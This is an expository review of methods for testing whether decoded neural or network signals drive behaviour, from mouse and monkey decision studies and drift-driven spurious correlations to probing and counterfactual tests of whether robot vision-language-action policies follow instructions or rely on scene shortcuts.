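A neuron that responds to the target sequence should be active on hits and misses, while one that follows the decision should be active on hits and false alarms. In trained mice, only one of 315 neurons in the part of cortex that first receives whisker signals responded to the target sequence itself, whereas 75 were active before the mice licked to report a decision. A researcher who looked only at correct trials could easily have mistaken these 75 for target detectors.

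The mouse also licks on both hits and false alarms, so the activity might reflect licking itself. Bale and colleagues found that the decision neurons became active before the lick and responded differently to early and late licks within a trial, while another 43 neurons tracked licking regardless of its role in the task. However, they sorted the neurons by eye and could not classify 136 of them. A mouse may also miss the target because it isn't paying attention or isn't thirsty, in which case neurons that track its alertness will differ between hits and misses.

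Another way to use errors is to calculate how much of a choice signal the stimulus alone would produce. Weiner and Ghose (2014), in *Rapid shape detection signals in area V4*, trained two monkeys to look at a patch of visual noise as soon as a shape appeared in it. A shape tends to trigger both extra spikes in V4, a visual area concerned with form, and an eye movement, so spikes will predict eye movements even if neither affects the other. If the shape were the only link, the probability of seeing n spikes and then an eye movement would be

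p(n, eye movement) = Σ p(x) p(n | x) p(eye movement | x),

where x is either "shape" or "noise". The researchers calculated how well the spikes would predict eye movements under this assumption and subtracted the result from what they observed. About half of the neurons still predicted the monkeys' eye movements. Only about 7% did so with timing and precision that could account for the behaviour, and the researchers considered only these plausible direct contributors to the decision.

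Many experiments separate a choice from the movement that reports it by adding a delay. Zaidel and colleagues made their monkeys wait between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds after the motion ended and, in their new recordings, analysed only activity from before the eye movement could begin. This excludes the movement but not the plan for it, since the monkeys always reported "right" by looking right. Comparing responses made with different body parts helps separate the choice from the plan. In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, researchers silenced part of LIP, a parietal area involved in planning eye movements, while monkeys chose freely between two targets by looking or reaching. The monkeys strongly avoided targets on the affected side when looking, but less so when reaching. If the silenced area had carried only a signal for the choice, the effect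 should have been equal in both cases.

### Silencing the neurons

LIP became a popular area for studying decisions because the activity of its neurons seems to reflect a decision forming. As a monkey watches moving dots, the firing of many LIP neurons ramps up or down, faster when the motion is stronger. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, confirmed this and tested whether the monkeys needed the activity. When two macaques judged the direction of motion, the average choice probability was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. The researchers injected muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, into one area or the other, and used electrodes to check that the neurons had stopped firing.

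Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus outside the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered, so drowsiness from the drug did not explain the loss. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no new bias towards either answer. The same injections did make them choose targets on the affected side less often in a free-choice task, so the drug was working. LIP therefore contributed much less to performance than MT, or nothing measurable, even though its choice signal was much stronger.

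Katz and colleagues considered whether other areas had taken over from the silenced LIP. They looked for signs of recovery within and across sessions and found none. They also put both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced LIP represents, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and still saw no clear impairment. They acknowledged that parallel processing elsewhere might make LIP unnecessary for this task even if it normally contributes.

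Six years later, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) reported compensation of this kind in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier study, in four macaques, and tracked their choices trial by trial. At first, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the 500th, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also started smaller in later sessions. Averaging over a long session or many sessions would have made the effect look weak.

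This weakens the conclusion that LIP plays no part in such decisions, but it doesn't establish that LIP accumulates the evidence. Silencing LIP consistently biased the animals against one side, while changes in sensitivity varied between animals. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both answers, so silencing one side should mainly produce a bias. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports that when monkeys with one LIP silenced still chose a target on the affected side, activity rose in frontal, parietal and temporal areas of both hemispheres, which supports the idea that other areas help.

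A positive result can also mislead. Silencing an area may impair behaviour by disturbing other areas that depend on its input, and those areas may be the ones that produce the behaviour. Researchers can learn more from silencing by measuring which choice signals survive it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* measures local field potentials, voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells, and compares their choice probabilities in MT and V4 before and after silencing the local neurons. A choice signal that remains when these neurons no longer fire must have reached the area from elsewhere.

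### Correlations produced by drift

All these designs depend on finding a real relationship between neural activity and something in the task, but false ones can easily appear. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Guido Meijer found in 2021 that the activity of 70% of neurons in mouse brains correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Neural activity and prices both drift slowly, and two slow signals will often rise or fall together by chance. A standard test makes this look like strong evidence because it counts every moment as a separate observation.

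The size of the error is easy to estimate for a simple kind of drift. If successive values of the two signals correlate at a and b, and these correlations decay steadily with time, then n trials carry about as much information as n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab) independent trials. With a = b = 0.95, 200 trials are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. A standard test on 200 trials treats any correlation above 0.14 as significant, but two unrelated signals that drift this much will typically show correlations of around 0.3 by chance.

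Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this problem affected a well-known finding. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent action values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. These values change slowly as the animal learns. The researchers simulated neurons whose firing wandered at random, and a standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when fewer than 10% should have been classified that way by chance. The analysis also classified 36% of neurons recorded from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, using action values from an unrelated simulation. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not help.

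Their remedy was to compare each neuron with action values from other sessions as well as its own. A neuron passes only if it matches its own session better than nearly all the others. In one set of recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this reduced the share of neurons classed as representing action values from 32% to 3.6%. However, the test recognised only 29% of simulated neurons that represented action values, so it could also miss real ones. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) applied several permutation tests to recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus, and found that slow drift could not fully explain the signals there.

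Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared ten methods on simulated recordings. Some familiar safeguards failed badly. Cross-validation, removing trends, and rotating one signal in time so that its end wraps round to its beginning all produced large numbers of false positives, up to 100% in some cases. Harris recommends three alternatives, depending on the experiment:

- If the experimenter set the task variable at random, generate many new sequences by the same random procedure and refit the model to each. The real sequence should be easier to predict from the neural activity than nearly all the invented ones.
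- If the variable is the animal's own behaviour, record several sessions under the same conditions and pair the neural activity from each with the behaviour from another. Five sessions allow 5! = 120 pairings, and the true one should stand out.
- If there is only one session, slide the neural recording forwards and backwards against the middle part of the behaviour. The true alignment should give the best prediction. This works only if one of the signals has no consistent trend from the start of a session to its end.

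Random sequences are harder to generate when each stimulus depends on the animal's earlier actions. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extends the first method to such experiments by taking those actions into account.

Recordings from a robot policy have the same weakness. Neighbouring moments in a run are similar, so a probe tested on held-out moments from runs in its training data may succeed by identifying the run. Holding out whole runs for testing avoids this.

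### What carries over to artificial networks

Several of these difficulties disappear in an artificial network. A researcher can run a policy twice with the same images, joint angles and random starting numbers, changing only one word of the command. Any difference in the first movements must come from that word. With a monkey, the noise differs on every trial, so experimenters can only compare averages. The researcher can also record every unit in the network, whereas electrodes sample a tiny fraction of the neurons that might matter. Mante and colleagues could work out the selection vector because they had full access to their trained network. A network with frozen weights also can't learn to compensate over a few hundred trials, the way the monkeys without LIP did.

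Interventions can also be more precise in artificial networks than in brains. Muscimol silences everything within a few millimetres, while in an artificial network a researcher can replace the activity of a single unit or copy in activity from another run (activation patching). But a network may hold several copies of the same information, and changing only one can produce a state that never occurs in normal operation.

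A policy might have two units, each at 1 when the command asks for the mug and at −1 when it asks for the plate. The robot fetches the mug if their sum is above 0.5, fetches the plate if it is below −0.5, and otherwise stalls. When the mug is requested, setting the first unit to 0 leaves a sum of 1, and the robot still fetches the mug. The unit therefore looks useless, although it contributes half of the signal. Setting it to −1 gives a sum of 0, and the robot stalls. But no command puts the two units in opposite states, so the stall is weak evidence of what the first unit does in ordinary runs. The robot goes to the plate only if both units are changed together.

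## What can the accuracy of a probe establish?

In the four kitchens, a probe scores 100% whether it has learned the command, the wall colour or the arm's movement. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by changing the data they train and test the probe on, without altering the network. What the score can establish also depends on where in the network the probe reads. If it reads at the words of the instruction, even a perfect score may show only that the network received the instruction.

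### New combinations of scene and command

Four kitchens and four commands make 16 combinations, but the demonstrations contain only four. A researcher can run the network on the other 12 and score the probe's answers against both the command and the task paired with that kitchen in the demonstrations. The command and the paired task always differ in these combinations, so a probe cannot score well on both. If its answers match the command 95% of the time, it is not using the wall colour to identify the task.

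The researcher can also train a new probe on 12 of the 16 combinations and test it on the other four, chosen so that each kitchen and each command appears in exactly one of them. The training data then includes every kitchen and every command, but none of the tested combinations.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind on MolmoBot, an open VLA. A linear probe on the vision-language part detected whether the gripper was touching the target object with 91.3% accuracy. In ordinary runs, contact comes at a predictable stage of the task, so the probe might have tracked only progress through the task. To test this, the researchers teleported the object into the gripper early, or out of it in the middle of a grasp. The same probe still detected contact with accuracy well above chance.

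Another probe, on MolmoBot's action expert, identified whether the robot was reaching, grasping, transporting or placing. When the researchers froze the arm during a reach, the decoded phase shifted towards grasping. They suggest that the network infers a grasp from stillness because the arm usually stops in the demonstrations when the gripper closes. The policy made the same mistake. During frozen reaches, the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. The probe therefore decoded the network's state accurately, but that state represented the wrong phase. A wrong answer on a new combination can come from an error in the probe or in the network, and here only the robot's behaviour could show which it was.

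### Probes that see only one input

A policy computes its activity from the images, the instruction, the joint angles and any random starting numbers, so the activity cannot contain more information about the instructed goal than these inputs contain together. It is therefore worth training baseline probes on the images alone, the instruction alone and the joint angles alone, using the same examples. If the image-only probe predicts the goal as well as a probe on the policy's activity, the second probe's accuracy gives no reason to think the instruction is involved.

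A researcher needs separate baselines for different moments in a run. In LIBERO-Goal, a baseline probe trained on the first image or the starting joint angles should be about 10% accurate, but either baseline may be much more accurate once the robot has begun to act.

An image-only probe is a better baseline when it uses features from the policy's own vision encoder, because a linear probe on raw pixels would struggle to recognise a plainly visible bowl. A joint-only probe has a different weakness, because the cameras show the arm and so reveal its posture even when the joint angles are withheld. MolmoBot's vision-language part receives no joint angles, yet a linear probe on its activity accounted for 92% of the variance in the gripper's position in simulated houses that it had not been trained on.

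Researchers can also remove an input from the network itself. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) compares how a model processes the same image, instruction and random noise with and without the robot's state, in 180 matched contexts for each way of feeding in the state. Its measures include how much the activity at the image tokens changes and how far attention from the instruction shifts across the image. Researchers can use this comparison to trace how the joint angles affect a network's internal activity, although a network may behave oddly when it loses an input it has always had.

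A probe's accuracy at the first layer is also a useful baseline for later layers. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) classified the goal from activity in π0.5. In the vision-language part, accuracy rose from 56.4% at the first layer to a peak of 76.4%, then fell to 68.9% at the last. In the action expert, it was 64.0% at the first layer and 62.6% at the last. Much of what these probes decoded was already available at the first layer, and the later layers of the action expert added almost nothing.

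### Control tasks with random labels

A probe might also succeed because it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags using representations from ELMo, a language model that encodes each word in the context of its sentence. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can only succeed at this task by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

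A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could learn the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

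Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when probes were applied to a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed tag makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

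A more basic difficulty for decoded goals is that random labels do not expose a confound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but a probe that reads the wall colour can be as selective as one that reads the command. Suppose a researcher gives each of the 200 kitchen demonstrations its own random task label. No probe can predict these labels on held-out demonstrations, so for either probe the control accuracy is about 25% and the selectivity about 75 points.

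A control task that gives each command a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words, does not help either. The real labels are also fixed for each command, so the control task is no harder than the real one. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, is therefore near zero even if the probe reads the command perfectly.

Shuffling the real labels within each value of the suspected confound is a better control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that separate "recovering" from "failed" states in language models. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by decoding only the position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes had a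 higher area under the ROC curve than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

With a robot, the researcher would shuffle the requested tasks among runs in the same scene. In the four kitchens, every run in a kitchen has the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and the selectivity is zero. This is the correct result, because these demonstrations can't be used to distinguish the command from the kitchen.

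### The target at the instruction tokens

Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving several commands in every scene. Besides their 60 simulated combinations, they built 36 in the real world, pairing each of six layouts with the same six items. They also trained a second set of probes to predict the scene from the same activity, averaged over the instruction tokens. The item and scene probes both scored close to 100% in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks.

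Each combination of scene and item appears in only one example, so every held-out example is a new pairing. A probe that used only the scene could predict the right item in at most one in six cases. The scene alone therefore cannot explain the near-perfect scores for the target.

The text can easily explain the probe's high scores, because the commands differ only in the item's name. That name makes the average over the instruction tokens differ between commands even before the first layer. A linear probe should be able to identify the item from that average, so a text-only baseline would also score about 100%. The high scores in later layers show that the name can still be decoded there, but not that the network has located the named item in the picture or is preparing to pick it up.

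The scores for the scene are more surprising, because the command contains very little information about which scene the robot is in. The network must have carried most of this information from the images to the instruction tokens.

Grant and colleagues found that a linear probe on the late layers of five VLAs classified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, although behaviour on many tasks hardly depended on the prompt. Their prompts included correct, empty and negated commands, which differ in wording or length, so a probe can tell them apart if the layers retain even a little information about the text.

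### Dividing the variance between scene and target

A probe's accuracy shows whether information about the target is present, but not how prominent it is. To compare the two influences, Jiang and colleagues broke the activity into 12 components, or recurring patterns, with a method called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation. They stacked the activity from before and after fine-tuning and approximated it as

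X ≈ ABᵀ, with every entry of A ≥ 0.

The columns of B are the patterns, and A gives the strength of each pattern for each combination of scene and item. Both versions of the network share the patterns, so the researchers could follow one component through fine-tuning.

For each component, they then measured how much of the variance in its strength they could explain with the scene labels alone (R²_S), the target labels alone (R²_T), or both added together (R²_ST). The part that only one factor can explain is

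U_target = R²_ST − R²_S and U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T.

The overlap is R²_S + R²_T − R²_ST, and 1 − R²_ST remains unexplained.

Suppose a researcher records a component's strength in eight runs. The instruction is for the mug in most of the white-kitchen runs and for the plate in most of the green-kitchen runs.

| Kitchen | Requested object | Runs | Strength before fine-tuning | Strength after fine-tuning |
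|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Mug | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| White | Plate | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Green | Mug | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Green | Plate | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Before fine-tuning, the mean strength is 3 and the squared deviations add up to 56. The strength averages 5.5 when the target is the mug and 0.5 when it is the plate, so the target labels explain 8 × 2.5² = 50 of the 56, and R²_T is 0.89. The strength averages 5 in the white kitchen and 1 in the green kitchen, so the scene labels explain 8 × 2² = 32, and R²_S is 0.57. Both sets of labels together explain all 56, so R²_ST is 1. Therefore U_target = 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 and U_scene = 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, with an overlap of 0.46.

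After fine-tuning, the figures are reversed, with a U_target of 0.11 and a U_scene of 0.43. The strengths in the six common runs are the same as before, so only the two unusual runs show that the component now depends mainly on the scene. If the researcher had recorded only the common runs, R²_S, R²_T and R²_ST would all be 1, and both unique shares would be zero.

In π0.5, the share of variance unique to the target fell and the share unique to the scene rose for all 12 components at every analysed layer from the second onwards. The components went from mostly target-dominated to mostly scene-dominated in both simulation and the real-world set. GR00T N1.7 showed the same kind of shift.

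The researchers also mapped π0.5's activity in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar examples close together. Before fine-tuning, the examples clustered by requested item in all four layers shown. After fine-tuning, they still clustered by item in the first layer, but they clustered by scene in the middle layers and were more scattered in the last. A map of 60 points is weak evidence by itself, since UMAP can distort distances, but it is consistent with the variance analysis.

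The target remained perfectly decodable even though its share of the variance shrank, because a probe can use a weak signal if the rest of the activity allows it to cancel out a stronger one. In the example, the component's strength after fine-tuning equals 3 + t + 2s, where t is 1 for the mug and −1 for the plate, and s is 1 for the white kitchen and −1 for the green one. No single cut-off on this number separates mug from plate. But if another component carries s alone, a linear probe can subtract twice its value and recover t exactly.

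The network might not perform the same subtraction when it chooses an action. The shift towards the scene is therefore a plausible reason why policies favour the familiar object, but Jiang and colleagues do not claim that it causes the failure. The analysis also averages activity over the instruction tokens and covers only the variation that 12 components can capture.

### The target at the image patches

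In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the target elsewhere, in the activity at individual image patches. They tested whether a linear probe could predict from a patch's activity whether that patch belonged to the requested object. Their policy was OpenWAM, a world-action model, and their test set combined 515 instructions with 256 simulated tabletop scenes, nearly all with two candidate objects. Within a scene, the image pixels and the robot's posture were identical across instructions, so any change in the activity had to come from the language.

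The main camera's image occupies 80 tokens, one for each patch. On average, about seven patches show the requested object, seven show another candidate and 66 show only background. The background patches were left out, because a probe that answered "not the target" for every patch would otherwise be right 91.1% of the time. The remaining patches were labelled 1 if they belonged to the requested object and 0 otherwise. A single linear probe was trained for all patches, scenes and instructions, then tested on layouts it had not seen. A separate probe was trained in this way at nine places in each of the network's 30 layers, which gave 270 probes for each version of the policy.

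The probe used activity from the first frame, before the robot moved. The tokens for this frame also receive no information from the tokens for later frames or actions, so the probe could not read the target from the robot's movement.

The score is the average of two rates: the share of target patches that the probe accepts and the share of other-object patches that it rejects. In a scene with two candidate objects, a probe with no information about the instruction averages exactly 50% over the two possible commands. Suppose it accepts a share p of the red cup's patches and a share q of the blue cup's, whatever the command. Its score is (p + 1 − q)/2 when the red cup is the target and (q + 1 − p)/2 when the blue cup is, so the average is ½ for any p and q. This is true even of a probe that perfectly identifies the object the policy usually chooses.

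The original OpenWAM largely ignored changed instructions, and the probes on it averaged 51.5% accuracy. After it was trained on counterfactual demonstrations, in which the same starting scene leads to different actions under different commands, the average rose to 77.5%. The probes became better at identifying both target and non-target patches, so a greater tendency to label patches as targets cannot explain the improvement. Accuracy also varied widely within the network. None of the 270 probes reached 90% on the original policy, but 91 did after the training.

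The test scenes came from the same collection as the training demonstrations, so familiarity may have helped the trained policy. On 15 separate scenes, probes scored 51.4% on the original policy and 65.9% on a version with less counterfactual training. The improvement extends to new scenes, but the gain is smaller, which may be due to the new scenes or the reduced training.

### Why both results can be true

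For policies that ignore instructions, one study finds the target almost perfectly decodable and the other finds it barely decodable. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used probes to answer different questions and tested different networks.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 | OpenWAM |
| Activity | Average over the instruction tokens | Each image patch separately |
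| Label | Which item the command names | Whether this patch shows the requested object |
| Best score without the command | About 17% | 50% |
| Result | Near 100% before and after fine-tuning | 51.5% at first, 77.5% after counterfactual training |

A probe can name the item in the command using only information about the text, but to classify a patch it needs the result of comparing the text with the picture. A network can have information about both at the same patch without having the result of that comparison in a form that a linear probe can read.

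Let v be 1 if a patch shows the red cup and −1 if it shows the blue one, and let ℓ be 1 if the command asks for the red cup and −1 if it asks for the blue one. The patch belongs to the target when v and ℓ match, that is, when vℓ = 1. A linear probe computes av + cℓ + b and labels the patch "target" if the result is positive. For the two matching cases, the results are a + c + b and −a − c + b. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive. For the two mismatched cases, the results are a − c + b and −a + c + b. Neither can be positive, so their sum, which is also 2b, cannot be positive. These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of a, c and b classifies all four cases correctly.

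A linear probe can therefore score near 50% even when the patch contains both v and ℓ. If the network computes the match and adds it to the patch's activity, a linear probe can read the match directly. A more powerful probe could multiply v by ℓ and score 100% whether or not the network had computed the match.

Averaging also affects what a probe can recover. If Jiang and colleagues had averaged over all the image patches, they would have lost the information about which patch belonged to which object. Averaging over the instruction tokens loses the word order but keeps some information about the item's name.

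One of their examples shows how a network might encode the name of the target without connecting it to the right object. They changed the requested item from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce in the same scene and examined the attention from the target words to the image. Attention is the weighting that determines how much information each token takes from the others. The attention from the target words stayed on the tomato sauce, which π0.5 then picked up. This is a single case, and attention alone does not establish why the robot reached there, but the example is consistent with the difference between the two probing results.

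### What decoding can rule out

If a probe scores near-perfectly on held-out combinations, the network had not lost the information by that layer, so such a loss cannot explain a wrong action. When a policy in Jiang and colleagues' experiments picks up the old item, its instruction tokens still encode the new item's name. A score at chance shows only that this kind of probe could not find the information at this location. Another kind of probe or another set of tokens might still reveal it.

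*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* builds this dependence into a definition. A variable z counts as realised in the activity a if

inf E[d(γ(a), z)] ≤ ε, taken over all readouts γ in a class V.

Here γ(a) is the readout's estimate, d measures its distance from the true value, and E is the average over examples. The infimum, inf, is the lowest average error that readouts in the class can approach. Whether z is realised thus depends on the chosen class V, such as all linear probes, and on the tolerated error ε. The definition does not require the policy to use z.

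Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to the question of use by examining how actions take shape. For each of four policies, they recorded one successful run and replayed its images and robot states with different instructions, keeping the random noise the same. At each layer they applied the policy's own action readout to the unfinished activity and measured

D = (1/d) ‖â_q − â_orig‖²,

where â_orig is the action prediction under the original instruction, â_q is the prediction under instruction q, and d is the number of values compared. Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, followed by the name of another visible item, and then by the name of something absent from the scene. The instruction therefore does affect the action computation. But D has no direction, so it cannot show whether asking for the milk moves the planned action any closer to the milk.

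They also estimated how much each input contributes to the action expert. For action token i and source token j, they added up what j passes to i through attention in every layer, called the result e_ij, and computed

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all source tokens k. Adding up these shares over the instruction tokens gives the instruction's share of the total. RoboTwin 2.0 in the table is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

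| Setting | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 25.6–27.9% | 18.5–23.4% |
| Real world | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | About 1.7% | About 12% |

Images or the robot's state had larger shares than the instruction in every setting. But an input with a small share can still have a large effect. On RoboTwin 2.0, replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success by about a third, though the instruction's share was only 1.7%. An image's total share is also larger partly because an image has many more tokens than a short command. Since image and instruction tokens exchange information in π0.5, some of what the action expert takes from the image may have come from the instruction.

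Ji and colleagues measured attention from OpenWAM's image patches to the words that distinguish one instruction from another in the same scene. After the longer counterfactual training, this attention fell by about a fifth, although the target had become much easier to decode. Across 24 instructions and two versions of the policy, attention had almost no correlation with success (−0.01). These results are not directly comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, who measured contributions to the action. But they are another reason for caution, because they show that a policy can follow instructions better while its image patches attend less to the distinctive words.

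Ji and colleagues also tested whether their patch probes predicted success. They compared the original OpenWAM with the less-trained version, running each of 36 instructions 20 times. After adjusting for the difference between the two versions, a probe score one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, was associated with about three times the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval was just above one to about nine. Within each version, the correlation was about 0.33 and not statistically significant. Even a clearer correlation would not show that the model uses the decoded information to control the arm, because a large, clearly visible object may be easier both to decode and to grasp.

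## How do you build inputs on which the instruction and the scene disagree?

To test whether a policy acts on an instruction that a probe can decode, researchers take a demonstration in which the instruction and the scene call for the same action, then change one or both until they call for different actions. The simplest design is a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ only in one chosen factor, such as the instruction.

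### Six kinds of change

The most direct method is to give a new instruction in a familiar scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language*. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks in which the instruction calls for something other than what LIBERO's demonstrations do in that layout. You can also keep the instruction and move the object. LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, swaps the positions of the requested object and another one on the table. Some tests change both the instruction and the layout.

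Fang and colleagues also ran policies with no instruction. This shows how much of a task a policy can do from the images alone, but not which input it follows when the two disagree, because an empty instruction can't conflict with the scene. An instruction can also name an object that isn't on the table, so that no reach is correct. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats such false premises as a separate problem and tests only tasks that the robot can carry out.

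A paraphrased instruction is a control. It changes the words but not the task, so a policy that fails on it may simply be sensitive to wording.

### Where each policy would reach

A policy with a *scene shortcut* does the task it learned in that scene even when the instruction has changed. A policy with an *instruction shortcut* goes to the named object's *training place*, where that object was in the demonstrations, even when the object is now elsewhere. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses LIBERO-Object to tell the two shortcuts apart.

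In every task in that suite, the target is at one of two fixed positions, called A and D here. It is at A in the demonstrations for the soup and the butter, and at D in those for the cream cheese and the orange juice. In a simplified version of the soup's scene, the soup is at A, the butter at B, the cream cheese at C and another item at D. The table shows where each kind of policy would reach.

| Change | Request | Layout | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Uses both inputs |
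|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Soup | Original | A | A | A |
| Paraphrase | Soup, reworded | Original | A | A | A |
| Object moved | Soup | Soup and butter swapped | A | A | B |
| New request | Butter | Original | A | A | B |
| New request | Cream cheese | Original | A | D | C |
| Both | Butter | Soup and butter swapped | A | A | A |
| Both | Cream cheese | Soup and cream cheese swapped | A | D | A |
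| Both | Cream cheese | Cream cheese moved to D | A | D | D |
| No instruction | None | Original | A | No prediction | No prediction |
| Absent object | Orange juice | Original, with no juice | A | D | Nowhere |

When the soup and butter swap places and someone asks for the soup, a policy that uses both inputs reaches for the soup at B. A policy that takes either shortcut reaches toward A, where the butter now stands, because A is both where the scene's usual task takes place and where the soup stood in training. If the robot picks up the butter, it probably took a shortcut, but you can't tell which one from this test.

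Asking for the butter in the original layout doesn't separate the shortcuts either, since the butter and the soup share a training place. Asking for the cream cheese does separate them, because the three explanations then predict three different places. This works only if the requested object's training place differs from both the place of the scene's usual task and the place where the object is now. Zhang and colleagues chose five scenes that meet both conditions.

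Changing both inputs can cancel the conflict. After the swap, the butter is at A, so all three policies go there when asked for it. Each of the other two rows that change both inputs isolates one shortcut. If the cream cheese changes places with the soup, only the instruction shortcut leads away from A. If the cream cheese moves to D, only the scene shortcut leads to A, and a policy that relies on the instruction shortcut still gets the right object.

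In the table, the scene shortcut is assumed to lead to a fixed place. A policy might instead have learned to fetch the soup in this scene, wherever the soup is. After the swap, that policy would go to B and appear to follow the instruction. Asking for the cream cheese would expose this policy too, because the policy would still fetch the soup.

An arm that reaches for the old place may still be using its camera rather than replaying a movement. To distinguish the two, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and then shifted the one at the old place by 10 cm. An arm that replayed its training coordinates would miss the shifted object, whereas one that had the wrong target but still used the camera would adjust to it.

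In two of Zhang and colleagues' five swapped scenes, the requested object landed on the other training place, where the policy might have gone just because it had learned to reach there. Their stricter count therefore leaves out reaches to it. They also moved three LIBERO-Goal objects to six new positions each and left the training places empty instead of putting a decoy there. They grouped these results by distance, since visual correction near the end of a reach could make up for a short move but probably not for one of more than 30 cm.

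### Nuisance and counterfactual changes

Chen and colleagues classify changes by whether the old action is still right. A *nuisance* change, such as a paraphrase or a new colour for the object, leaves the required action the same. A *counterfactual* change requires a different action. In their notation, a\*(s, ℓ) is the action required by scene s and instruction ℓ, including the target and its location but ignoring incidental differences in movement. If s′ and ℓ′ are the scene and instruction after the change, then

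Δₐ = 1 if a\*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a\*(s, ℓ), and 0 otherwise.

A second indicator is for their idealised lookup policy. If k(ℓ) is the training instruction that it matches to ℓ, then

Δₖ = 1 if k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ), and 0 otherwise.

For a simple paraphrase, Δₖ and Δₐ are both 0, and the lookup policy succeeds. When the soup and butter swap places, Δₖ is 0 but Δₐ is 1, so the lookup policy repeats an action that is now wrong. When the instruction requests a different object or goal, Δₐ is always 1, but Δₖ is 1 only if the new sentence is closer to another training instruction than to the original. A policy can therefore respond to a new instruction and still fail, by switching to another familiar task that is also wrong.

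Averaging over both types of change can hide the problem. A policy that scores 95% on two nuisance tests and 15% on two counterfactual tests averages 55%, which looks like moderate robustness. The separate scores show that the policy is robust only to changes where its old action still works.

The distinction is less clear when an object is moved only slightly. Shifting it by 10 cm changes where the arm must go, but a familiar reach with some visual correction may still succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore also report their results without such cases.

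### What makes a pair valid

When only the instruction changes, the first camera images and the robot's pose should be identical, as they were in the probing scenes of Ji and colleagues. If a researcher moves an object, the images have to differ, but the rest of the scene and the robot's starting pose can stay the same.

The two runs also need the same sampling noise, so that any difference in the first batch of planned actions comes from the changed input. Later differences are harder to attribute because the camera images diverge once the arm moves differently. Researchers therefore repeat each pair with several random seeds.

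Both goals must be achievable, and the policy must actually receive the new instruction. Chen and colleagues found that LIBERO-PRO's released code took the instruction from a file name that still contained the original command, while the success check used the new task. A policy that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed and appeared to be relying on the scene instead. After correcting this, they ran a script that read the delivered instruction and had access to the true object positions. It succeeded in 90 of 100 runs on the new requests in the Object suite, so most of these tasks were feasible and the new instructions were being delivered.

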